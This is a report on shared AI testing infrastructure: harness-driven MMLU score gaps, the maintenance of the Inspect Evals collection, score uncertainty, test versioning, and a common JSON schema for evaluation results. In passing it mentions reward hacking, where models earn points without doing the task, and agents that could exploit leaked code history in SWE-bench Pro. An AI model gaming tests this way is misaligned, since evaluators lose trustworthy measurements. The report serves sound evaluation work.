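# Shared Open Tests, Common Result Formats and Sandbox Trials for AI Assurance

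## What shared testing infrastructure consists of and why it might need public support

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. A developer builds the model or the product around it, a deployer puts the product to use, and a tester tests it. One organisation may have more than one of these roles. If a hospital uses a chatbot to book appointments, the hospital is the deployer, and the developers are the software company that wrote the chatbot and the laboratory whose language model produces the replies. Any of them could test the chatbot or hire someone else to. A test is first-party if the system's developer ran it and third-party if someone independent did.

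A chatbot that patients use is an application, made up of a language model and the data, instructions, filters and tools around it. Evaluating either the application or the model means choosing tests, running them and judging the results. Organisations duplicate much of this work and record their results in ways that others cannot compare. Shared testing infrastructure consists of the resources they can use in common instead: test questions, the software that runs them, a format for results, explanations of those results, and experience from organised trials.

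### One model, two scores

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two different scores, 63.7 percent and 48.8 percent, on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, describes 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 14,079 of them reserved for testing. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25 percent. If every question counts equally, the gap between the two scores is about 2,100 questions.

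The low score appeared on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Users noticed it because Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports a score of 63.4. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the harness, the software that feeds test items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. Hugging Face ran several models through the MMLU creators' code, Stanford University's HELM, and the harness the leaderboard used, which came from the non-profit group EleutherAI.

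| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. The harness has to turn those probabilities into a choice among A, B, C and D.

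The prompts differed slightly. The original code opened with a line naming the subject, then gave the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". HELM's prompt added "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's did too, but it omitted the subject line and put "Choices:" above the options. Because each probability depends on all the preceding text, even these small differences change the probabilities, sometimes enough to change which option ranks highest. All three harnesses also placed five solved examples before each question to show the model what an answer should look like, which made the prompts long. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, the person who had implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper pointed out that the software cut off the beginning of some prompts, so results also depended on how much text the model could take in.

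The harnesses differed more in how they read off the answer. Suppose the right answer is B, and after "Answer:" the model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, "C" 0.15, "A" 0.10, "D" 0.05 and the word "The" 0.40. The original code compared only the four letters, so it would pick B and award the point. HELM took the token the model would write next, which is "The", so it would award no point.

EleutherAI's harness compared whole answers by multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens (in practice it added their logarithms, which gives the same ranking). If the right answer has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, it scores 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. A wrong answer with three tokens at 0.4 each scores 0.4³, or 0.064, about four times as much, although the model gave each of its tokens a lower probability. MMLU has many questions where this could happen. One, about how glucose enters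 a muscle cell, includes the wrong answer "via hexokinase" and the correct answer "via protein transporters called GLUT4". EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes this bias towards short answers and a remedy, dividing the summed logarithms by the number of tokens, which would make the right answer win in the first example. But models split text into tokens differently, so the remedy does not adjust all models' scores in the same way.

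A model's score can change by several points depending on how its answer is read off, even when little else changes. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) scored the same MMLU questions by answer letter and by answer text. Mistral-7B got 58.6 by letter and 48.3 by text, and Mixtral-8x7B got 67.1 and 59.7. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher by text, with 24.5 by letter and 27.6 by text. Because the difference varies in size and direction between models, adding a fixed correction to a score from one harness cannot convert it into a score from the other.

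The prompt and the method of reading off answers may not explain the whole gap. A participant in another forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, reported a fault in how the leaderboard's version of the harness handled tokens, and estimated that it lowered LLaMA-based models' scores by around five points on average. Hugging Face's three runs differed in several respects at once, so they cannot show how many of the 14.9 points each cause contributed.

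The choice of program changed how the models ranked as well as their absolute scores, which some users of the leaderboard thought unimportant because every model faced the same prompt. Falcon 40B led LLaMA 65B by 3.9 points on EleutherAI's harness but trailed it by 7.8 and 6.6 points on the other two programs. A deployer choosing between the two models would have chosen differently depending on which program had produced the ranking.

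EleutherAI's contributors soon matched their MMLU code to the original, but the general problem has persisted. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-14B, with four MMLU set-ups. Three gave scores between 75.2 and 77.2 percent. The fourth gave 21.1 percent, because the scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply and the prompt's chat formatting did not reliably put it there. The same contrast between set-ups produced a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 on Mistral-7B. Verma also scored one fixed set of answers to a mathematics benchmark, changing only the rule for finding the final number in the text, and the score ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 percent. The three sound MMLU set-ups agreed to within two points, which is somewhat reassuring, though different models' scores are often closer than that.

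### What one organisation can pass to another

Hugging Face could solve the puzzle because the questions and all three programs were open to inspection. Outsiders often lack this access. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google reported an MMLU score of 71.8 for Gemini, while outside researchers reported 65.22. It criticizes many developers for publishing too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them.

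In the LLaMA case, test items were the only thing everyone already shared. These include questions, an answer key and sometimes a scoring rule. Each user still has to write code to run them, and can miss details in doing so. Biderman and colleagues mention a benchmark of four-option questions in which one question has five options, and note that averaging MMLU over subjects instead of over questions changes the result by several percentage points. A test suite, which is a maintained collection of benchmarks and other tests that can run together, saves each new user from having to discover such details alone.

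When testers share software, they share the procedure itself, including decisions that nobody thought to write down. A tester can send a colleague one configuration file and a version number, and the colleague can run the same test. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends common software partly because it lowers the risk of errors in code that each team writes for itself. A fault in a widely used harness affects everyone who relies on it, as LLaMA's users found, though a repair also reaches all of them.

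A common format lets organisations that use different software share results. An evaluation schema is an agreed, machine-readable list of fields that record who ran an evaluation, on which model, with which harness and settings, and with what scores. The entry for one run is an evaluation record. If both LLaMA scores had come with such a record, a reader could have quickly seen that the harnesses differed. Every Eval Ever, a schema and public database from Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), keeps both scores for this reason. A record can also link to item-level data, meaning the prompt, output and score for every question, which lets others look for the cause of a discrepancy without paying for a new run.

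Even a complete record of a test can mislead someone who does not know what the test was for. The explanation of a result covers what the testers set out to measure, how uncertain the score is and which situations it does not apply to. For example, a high MMLU score is evidence of exam-style knowledge, but it is little evidence that a hospital's chatbot will book the right patient with the right doctor.

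Some lessons emerge only when people test a real product together. A sandbox trial is an organised, time-limited exercise in which deployers have real applications tested with outside help. Singapore has run such trials. (In software engineering, "sandbox" instead means an isolated environment in which a program can do no damage.) Other organisations can learn from a trial which tests proved impractical, what information a tester needs from the deployer, and how the two sides agreed on what counts as a failure. The UK government found few forums in Britain for joint research on assurance. It also found that some firms withhold information from testers because they fear exposing trade secrets or because nobody has told them what testers need.

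None of these things gives a tester computing power or access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reasonably counts both as part of evaluation infrastructure. For instance, many companies that offer their models over the internet do not reveal token probabilities. An outside tester with a free copy of the original MMLU code cannot use its method of comparing the probabilities of the answer letters on those models.

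### Why each firm may wait for another to build it

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Open software and open formats fit this definition well because, for example, a thousand testers can use the same harness without diminishing it. Batzner and colleagues apply the idea to evaluation infrastructure as a whole, which everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build.

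A test suite might cost 100 to build and be worth 20 to each of ten firms. Together the firms would gain 200, twice the cost, but none would build the suite alone, because it would spend 100 to gain 20. If all ten split the cost, each pays 10 and comes out 10 ahead. If one firm stays out, the other nine pay about 11 each and still benefit, while the tenth gains the full 20 without paying. Every firm therefore has a reason to free ride. The arrangement can survive a few free riders, but if only four firms are willing to pay, each would owe 25 for a gain of 20, and the suite would not get built.

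The opposite failure is duplication. If the suite were worth 120 to each of the ten firms, and each built its own version and kept it private, together they would spend 1,000 on ten suites when one would have been enough.

The first example alone doesn't show that a government should pay, since ten firms could sign a contract and split the cost. The case for public funding is stronger when much of the benefit goes to people outside the group. Suppose each of the ten firms gains only 8, for a total of 80, and their customers gain another 40 from safer products. The suite is then worth 120 to society and costs 100, but the firms would not build it even if they cooperated perfectly. Independence is another argument for public funding. Biderman and colleagues remark that developers use evaluations as advertisements, which makes them an awkward source of funding for the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling*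 (2026) argues for public funding of benchmarks on a par with other scientific measurement, with legal protection from the companies whose systems the tests cover.

However, the simple example understates what organisations will do for research or reputation, since a university and a non-profit group built the two general harnesses in the LLaMA case. Real gains are also much harder to know than the figure of 20 above, and a firm that expects a bill in proportion to its gain has a strong incentive to understate it.

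### Open to everyone or shared among members

A resource is fully open if anyone may use, copy and inspect it. The alternative is to share it only among members who pay, contribute data or accept confidentiality rules. If ten firms each pay 10 for a test suite, membership addresses free riding by denying access to firms that do not pay. But it also excludes an eleventh firm that would gain only 5 from the suite, even though serving that firm would cost almost nothing. Outsiders also cannot check the members' results.

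Test items make the choice between open and closed infrastructure harder because they can become less useful once they are shared. When questions circulate freely, they or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data. This contamination inflates the model's later scores. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. Firms may also be willing to tell twenty fellow members about an embarrassing failure that they would never publish. A sensible arrangement may well combine open software and an open format with some closed test items.

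*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) warns against equating open source with a public good. An open licence lets people copy a test suite, but it does not guarantee that anyone will keep correcting its errors.

### What a shared resource cannot settle

A common test differs from a certificate, in which some body vouches that a product, process or person meets a stated requirement. The UK government left the certification of AI products outside its roadmap. It was wary even of certifying the processes that assurance firms use, because best practice is still forming and a quality mark could suggest agreement that doesn't exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects independent testers to help turn research into certification schemes, but this would take work beyond the tests themselves.

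A common test also does not suit every use. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of an evaluation. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes trials of its assurance framework on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. The trials revealed problems specific to each system that a general benchmark would probably have missed.

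Organizations that share a result format can still disagree about what is safe. Suppose two hospitals read a record showing that, in 1,000 test conversations, a chatbot gave medical advice four times when it should have referred the patient to a nurse. One hospital accepts that rate and has a nurse read the transcripts every evening. The other will not accept any such case. Both understand the record, but they disagree about how much risk their patients should bear.

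## Building and maintaining a common test suite

Inspect Evals is an open collection of ready-made tests for language models. They run on Inspect, a harness that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released in May 2024. AISI created the collection with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented the collection as a way to bring benchmark code out of separate organisations and open it to peer review.

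The collection now holds more than 120 benchmarks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Some have several parts, so users can run over 200 tasks in total. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the collection. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) came out on 23 November. Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a 2025 funding request, lists AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the research organisation RAND and the evaluation nonprofit METR as users.

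### Choosing tests

Researchers publish new benchmarks faster than anyone can add them to a collection. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of Inspect Evals chose among them over eight months, when the collection had a little over 70 tests. They preferred tests that other researchers cite, that come from a major laboratory or academic group, and that still separate strong models from one another. They also preferred tasks that require a model to act, such as repairing a program, over questions and answers, and they gave priority to subjects that the collection barely covered.

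Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* adds that at least one leading model should already have a published score on the test. Otherwise the maintainers have nothing to compare a new implementation with. The rule makes mistakes easier to find, but it favours older tests, which have had more time to leak into training data. It also tends to exclude a test that a hospital wrote for its own use, even if the test is good.

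### Splitting a test into parts

The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* divides every test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of prompts (inputs), each paired with the right answer or grading instructions (the target). The solver produces an answer to each prompt. It can be a single call to the model or an agent, which lets the model use tools such as a command line over many turns. The scorer compares the answer with the target.

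SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, takes a few lines of code in this form. The code specifies which columns hold the question and the answer, sends each question to the model once, and uses a model to judge whether the reply agrees with the answer. To test whether web search helps, a user can replace the solver and keep the same questions and grading. A scorer for multiple-choice questions can be reused across many benchmarks.

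A test's answers still have to be in the format the scorer uses. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stores its correct answers as numbers starting from 0, while Inspect's multiple-choice scorer uses letters, so the code has to turn 0 into A. If it turned 1 into A, the program would run without an error message but mark right answers wrong.

Default settings can also make comparisons misleading. When a test needs a model as grader, Inspect uses the model under test unless the user names another. If a user tested two models with the same command, each would then grade its own work. Anyone comparing models should choose one grader and use it for all of them.

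### From a volunteer's plan to accepted code

Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan setting out what the benchmark covered, how it scored answers and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began, because a misreading of the original paper is much easier to correct at that stage. They then reviewed a draft of the code, and the volunteer submitted a final version with a report of the scores it produced. Volunteers also worked in pairs, running each other's tests on part of the data.

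Automated checks confirmed that the code ran, and reviewers read logs to see whether a leading model or a person could complete the items. An agent scores zero whether its command-line tool is broken or it lacks the skill, so reviewers can't distinguish the two from the average score. Logs can also reveal reward hacking, where a model earns points without doing the task.

Inspect Evals later asked for more documentation. Its *Evaluation Checklist* required a review of whether the test measures what its name suggests, an analysis of transcripts from each model, and a report of results. Because preparing these documents by hand is a lot of work, it recommended that AI agents draft them. A human maintainer then read the code. The project's *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* also asks contributors to document the data's source and licence, the scoring, and every departure from the original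 paper. Without such notes, a later maintainer can't tell a deliberate change from a mistake and may undo a change that was correct.

Abbas and colleagues concluded that cohorts let the collection grow while maintaining quality, but they don't report how many errors surfaced afterwards. Arcadia Impact asked for feedback in September 2025 and received replies from staff at AISI and CAISI. One of the problems it recorded was that some users didn't trust the implementations and ran their own checks. If every user repeats the checks, the shared suite saves much less work than it should.

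### Matching the published score

Contributors ran leading models on each new test and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5 percent. Abbas and colleagues found such differences fairly often, because benchmark papers frequently omit details such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) or the exact service the researchers used to access the model.

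The check could also miss small errors because contributors were allowed to save money by using a random subset of items, up to $100 in cost or 10 to 20 percent of the data. Suppose the subset has 100 items, the published score is 70 percent and the tolerance is five percentage points. A correct implementation would fall outside the tolerance by chance about a quarter of the time, and one with a fault that lowers scores by five points would pass about half the time. A subset of this size will expose a badly broken scorer but can easily miss a slightly wrong prompt.

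Close matches are nevertheless possible. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares 18 published scores with those from its own rewritten harness, and the median difference is about two points. Two scores differed by about 13 points. Dream-7B, for instance, had a published score of 57.9 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but scored 44.5 in the new harness. Its developers' script generated or processed the answers differently. The researchers kept their own settings to treat all models alike. Reproducing a published score requires the original settings, but comparing models may require the same settings for all of them. A maintainer has to decide which purpose the default settings should serve.

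With agents, the software that runs the model, called the harness, matters even more. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, with one harness and 55.4 percent with another. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) traces an open model's disappointing scores to harnesses that left out the tools and message format it had trained with. Once the researchers restored both, the scores matched OpenAI's published ones. Abbas and colleagues chose not to tune prompts or harnesses for each model, and acknowledged that this can favour models that suit the standard prompt.

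A published score isn't always a good target, either. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that one harness recovered 61 of 66 published agent scores, but it exceeded 17 of those, so it reproduced only 44. Four of the five scores it failed to reach were on SWE-bench Pro, whose public files expose the later history of the code that the agent has to change, so the harness's lower scores there may be more accurate than the published ones.

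### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a system answers 140 of 200 items correctly, which is 70 percent. If the items are a random draw from all the questions the testers could have asked, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 200, or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 64 to 76 percent.

A second system gets 146 right, or 73 percent, with a standard error of 3.1 points. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.1²), or 4.5 points. The interval around the three-point lead therefore runs from −5.8 to +11.8 points, so the lead is very weak evidence that the second system is better.

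Because both systems answered the same items, Abbas and colleagues recommend also comparing them item by item. Suppose both got 130 items right, the first system alone got 10 right and the second alone got 16 right. The score difference is +1 on 16 items, −1 on 10 and zero on the other 174. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.359, and dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The interval narrows to between −2 and +8, which still includes zero. If these proportions held, the testers would need about 550 items for the interval to exclude zero, compared with about 1,740 without pairing. Pairing requires item-level data but no extra testing.

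Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* advises users to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise. A user who applies this to the standard error printed beside one score, 3.2 points, gets a threshold of about 6.4 points. This is too low for an unpaired comparison of these two systems, where the margin is 8.8 points.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so testers may run each item several times. This reduces the variation between runs, but not the error from having only 200 questions. In the example, the variance of a single result is 0.21. Suppose that 0.06 of it comes from the model's inconsistency on each item and 0.15 from differences in item difficulty. With K runs of n items, the standard error is √((0.15 + 0.06/K) / n).

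| Design | Answers to pay for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 200 items, two runs | 400 | 3.0 points |
| 400 items, one run | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 200 items, ten runs | 2,000 | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 items, one run | 2,000 | 1.0 point |

Adding new items reduces random error much more than repeating runs does, though new items may not exist. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 200 items as 2,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 1.0 point when the correct figure is 2.8. If only these 200 items matter, for example because they are the complete list of procedures a chatbot must handle, repeated runs reduce all the random error that matters, but they can't correct a wrong answer key.

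To choose the number of repeats, K, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random items ten times each and estimate the inconsistency between runs and the variance between items. They then increase K until the inconsistency divided by K is much smaller than the variance between items. With the figures above, four runs would reduce the first term to 0.015, compared with 0.15 for the variance between items, and further runs would add little.

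### Releasing changes without spoiling comparisons

Tests change after release as people fix bugs, correct data and adjust time limits. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a version number and letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter advances when users need to change how they call the test. Results are therefore comparable between 3-A and 3-B but may not be between 3-A and 4-A.

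MLE-bench, which has agents compete in machine learning contests, moved from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026. The maintainers raised the time limit for each item to six minutes and added settings for processor and memory. If a newer model scores higher on 4-B than an older one did on 3-A, it might be better, or it might just have had more time. Inspect Evals suggests either running the old model again on the new version or installing the old version and running the new model on that. Both options mean paying for another run, and developers eventually withdraw old models, so using the old version of the test is sometimes the only choice.

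### How tests break

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected problem reports from 57 open harnesses and sorted 16,560 of them by cause, using an AI classifier checked against human labels. Missing features accounted for 24.3 percent, poor documentation for 20.3 percent and missing checks on inputs or outputs for 17.2 percent. Only 8.3 percent concerned code that ran but computed the wrong result. That share probably understates the problem, since users can only report errors they notice, and a plausible wrong score is easy to overlook.

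EleutherAI's harness provides several examples. One fault gave a Llama model nearly perfect scores for summarising long documents, and a user discovered it only by comparing those scores with published ones. A test of social bias relied on "unknown" answers being at fixed positions in a list, so it misclassified over 8,000 answers on a dataset with a different layout. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 61.5 percent or 7.0 percent depending on which of two supported programs ran the model.

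Crashes can distort a score too. When a system gets 140 of 200 items right and 10 items crash, it scores 70 percent if the harness counts crashes as wrong answers and 73.7 percent if it leaves them out. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported the number of failed runs beside the main score. Most dropped failed runs without showing how many. *Position* (2026) describes a harness that recorded every failed script as a success because of a mismatch between two parts of the software.

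Tests can also fail because the software they depend on changes. Arcadia Impact reports that some tests stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of software they relied on. Maintainers notice a failure like this, but they can miss updates that change a test's behaviour without stopping it. One of the collection's science benchmarks still can't run on Python versions newer than 3.12 because it needs a component that isn't installed on them.

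Zhao and colleagues suggest fixing the exact versions of data and software, and adding a quick check that reports an error when either changes. They also recommend testing the scorer on cases with a known outcome. For example, a scorer that measures how close a summary is to a reference text should give the reference itself the highest score. A second, independently written scorer can catch errors that such checks miss. Few harnesses help users spot problems in the results. Only 22.8 percent of the 57 calculate uncertainty, and 8.8 percent alert users when scores fall between runs.

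People must be available to repair a test suite when something breaks. Arcadia Impact aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days, but estimated in 2025 that it would have at most two thirds of the engineering time this required.

### Who decides what goes in

By 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals had found that they could not keep adding tests to a single reviewed package. Tests in one package share supporting software, so requiring a specific version for one test could create a conflict with another. Thorough review also discouraged contributors. Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept the code for new tests in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to an exact snapshot of it.

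Inspect Evals automatically checks that the snapshot exists and doesn't duplicate an existing test. Claude, an AI model, then checks that the test has the necessary parts, matches its description and contains no obviously malicious code. Tests no longer have to meet the guidelines on validity and scoring to be listed. This makes tests easier to share, but a listing gives users less assurance than acceptance once did, so they have to do more of the checking themselves. For the older tests, only contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance may now propose code changes, while everyone else can report problems and upload logs.

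EleutherAI's harness favours breadth and open contribution, with volunteers adding academic benchmarks, often through short configuration files. Stanford's researchers select HELM's tests centrally and measure more qualities of each model. When they introduced HELM in 2022, they measured seven on its core tests, including accuracy, fairness and robustness to small changes in the prompt. Measuring more qualities gives a fuller picture of a model but takes more work for each test, and central selection gives outsiders less say over what is measured.

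Inspect is particularly strong at testing agents. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, only 28.1 percent of harnesses supported interactive agent tests, and broad benchmark suites, a group that includes EleutherAI's, generally did not. EleutherAI's harness may well be better for comparing downloadable models on many academic benchmarks, but testing whether a model can break into a computer system requires something like Inspect.

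Moving to a shared harness has drawbacks. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* anticipated weeks of work to convert existing tests, new bugs, and a longer wait for features that outside maintainers might not consider urgent. Apollo, which tests models for deception, switched anyway after a three-month trial. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* quotes Apollo's reason: "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, so it can share the core without waiting for others to build the rest.

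Maintainers can also reuse one another's code. Inspect Evals, for example, encourages contributors to adapt code from EleutherAI's harness and HELM. This saves time but weakens later checks, because when one harness uses a scorer copied from another, matching results are no evidence that the scorer is right.

### Retiring a test

Maintainers have to retire some tests because the data is no longer available. The host of MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems, took it down after the publisher Art of Problem Solving issued a copyright notice. Inspect Evals kept MATH in its catalogue with a note explaining the removal, so that anyone who finds an old score can learn why they can't reproduce it. Other tests stop being useful when nearly every model passes them or the answers have leaked.

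Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats removing a test as a breaking change, which requires a new major version number for the whole package. Users can still install an earlier release to reproduce old results if the data and the model remain available.

Duplicates may also need pruning. The combined catalogue in UK AISI's *Evals* lists two implementations each of SWE-bench Verified, DS-1000 and SWE-bench Pro. But one version of SWE-bench Pro hides the later code history that agents could exploit, so merging the two or comparing their scores as if they came from the same test would be a mistake.

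Moving tests to outside repositories creates a new way for them to disappear. An author who loses interest may leave a snapshot that runs until other software changes and nobody repairs it. If the author deletes the repository, users lose the test unless someone has kept a copy.

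## Recording results in a common format

Papers print test scores in tables, leaderboards publish them as spreadsheets, and each test harness logs them in its own format. Anyone comparing results from several of these sources has to collect the test settings by hand, if they were recorded.

Every Eval Ever is a schema and public database intended to store all evaluation results in one format, including both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores. The EvalEval Coalition launched it in February 2026. According to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition. Every Eval Ever translates results from other software and doesn't run tests itself, so testers can adopt the format and keep using their existing harness.

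IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* traces the project to a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The organisers followed the example of Croissant, a standard for describing a dataset in a single machine-readable record, and adopted its open drafting process. Batzner and colleagues collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110. They accepted a field if an existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. Other information had to go into free-form slots or be left out. These rules kept the list realistic, but they also excluded from the standard fields anything that evaluators should record but never have.

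### What goes into a record

A record is a JSON file, a text file of named fields that both people and programs can read. The invented example below describes an independent laboratory's test of a model on 200 questions about hospital appointments. The model answered 140 of them correctly.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "appointments/example-ai/model-a/1780000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000",
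  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Testing Ltd",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.0"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model A",
    "id": "example-ai/model-a",
    "inference_platform": "example-cloud"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "appointments",
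    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "appointments", "source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous", "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.70,
      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": {"value": 0.032}, "num_samples": 200}
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 512}
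    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl", "file_path": "example_samples.jsonl", "total_rows": 200
  }
}
```

The source block identifies who produced the result and how it reached the database. "Evaluation_run" means the data come directly from a test run, while "documentation" means someone copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. The block also specifies whether the evaluator was the model's developer or someone independent. When a website republishes a developer's own score, however, a contributor could label the record third-party because the website is independent. A reader looking for independent tests would then find the developer's figure. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of comments on the schema, includes a proposal to base the label on whoever originally produced the score.

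The model block records which model was tested and how the tester accessed it. Testers who used a company's online service enter that service as the inference platform, while those who ran the model on local machines enter the software and its version as the inference engine. These details matter because the same model can give different answers on different services or software versions.

The generation settings include the temperature and maximum reply length. For an agent, they can also include its tools, time limit and the isolated environment it worked in. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, because a guessed default would look like a fact.

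A results entry records the score, the range of the scale, and whether higher or lower scores are better. Readers need these details to interpret the score, since 0.31 is good if it measures how often a model produces toxic text but poor if it measures how often the model's programs work. The entry can also include the uncertainty, which in the example is a standard error of 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

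The last block is an optional companion file of item-level data. Each line holds one question, the expected answer, the model's reply, its score and how the scorer extracted the answer. For agents, the file can hold the whole exchange, including tool calls. Each line can also include a hash, a short code that software computes from the question and the expected answer, so that two testers who numbered the same questions differently can match them.

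Much of the example is optional. The laboratory could delete the platform, the uncertainty, the generation settings and the companion file, and the record would still be valid.

### Two perplexities from one total loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Engineers often use it to check how much a model has degraded after they compress it to make it cheaper to run. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the total loss L is the sum over the whole text. Perplexity per token is exp(L / number of tokens) and perplexity per word is exp(L / number of words), so the same predictions give two different figures.

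Batzner and colleagues found both kinds in circulation under one name. The scripts that accompany GPTQ, a compression method, divide by tokens, while EleutherAI's harness reports perplexity by word and by byte. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Because the total loss is the same, the two figures have a simple relationship:

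ln(word perplexity) = (tokens per word) × ln(token perplexity)

The logarithms are 2.17 and 1.70, so the text has about 1.28 tokens per word. Suppose an engineer compresses the model and reports a perplexity of 6.5 per token.

| Version of the model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| Compressed (invented) | 6.5 | about 11.0 |

Someone who compared the engineer's 6.5 with a published 8.79 would conclude that compression had improved the model, though the compressed model is worse on either measure. No single conversion factor works for all models, because they split text into tokens differently. OPT-6.7B's figures of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word imply only about 1.05 tokens per word.

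In Every Eval Ever, the converter for EleutherAI's harness keeps perplexity per word and per byte under separate names, and the people who contributed the GPTQ results labelled them as per token. These labels keep the measures distinct only if contributors name metrics consistently. In the July review, the metric identifier field had nine open comments, more than any other part of the schema.

### From a log file to a stored record

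Few people would fill in such a file by hand for every test, so the project provides converters for HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. Contributors have written others for public leaderboards. Each converter has to handle differences in how its source records results. HELM spreads the data from one run over several files, which the converter must combine. EleutherAI's harness records whether a higher score is better, so the converter reverses that value to fill in "lower_is_better". Inspect logs can use different names for the same model depending on the service, and the converter tries to convert these to a standard name.

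Converters can also introduce errors. If an item in a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numeric score, the converter scores it zero and marks it wrong. If the harness left crashed items out of its average, the converted items will give a lower average than the reported one. A tester adopting a converter should recompute the main score from the item file and check that it matches the reported one.

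Before a record enters the database, software checks that it has the required fields, that each value is of the right type, and that any files it mentions exist. It also warns about likely duplicates. These checks catch malformed records, but they don't detect an incorrect temperature or some misspelled field names. The schema rejects unknown fields at the top level, but the February version (0.2.0), which Hugging Face hosts, accepts any extra field among the generation settings. If a contributor typed "temprature", the validator would accept it as additional information, and the record would have no temperature.

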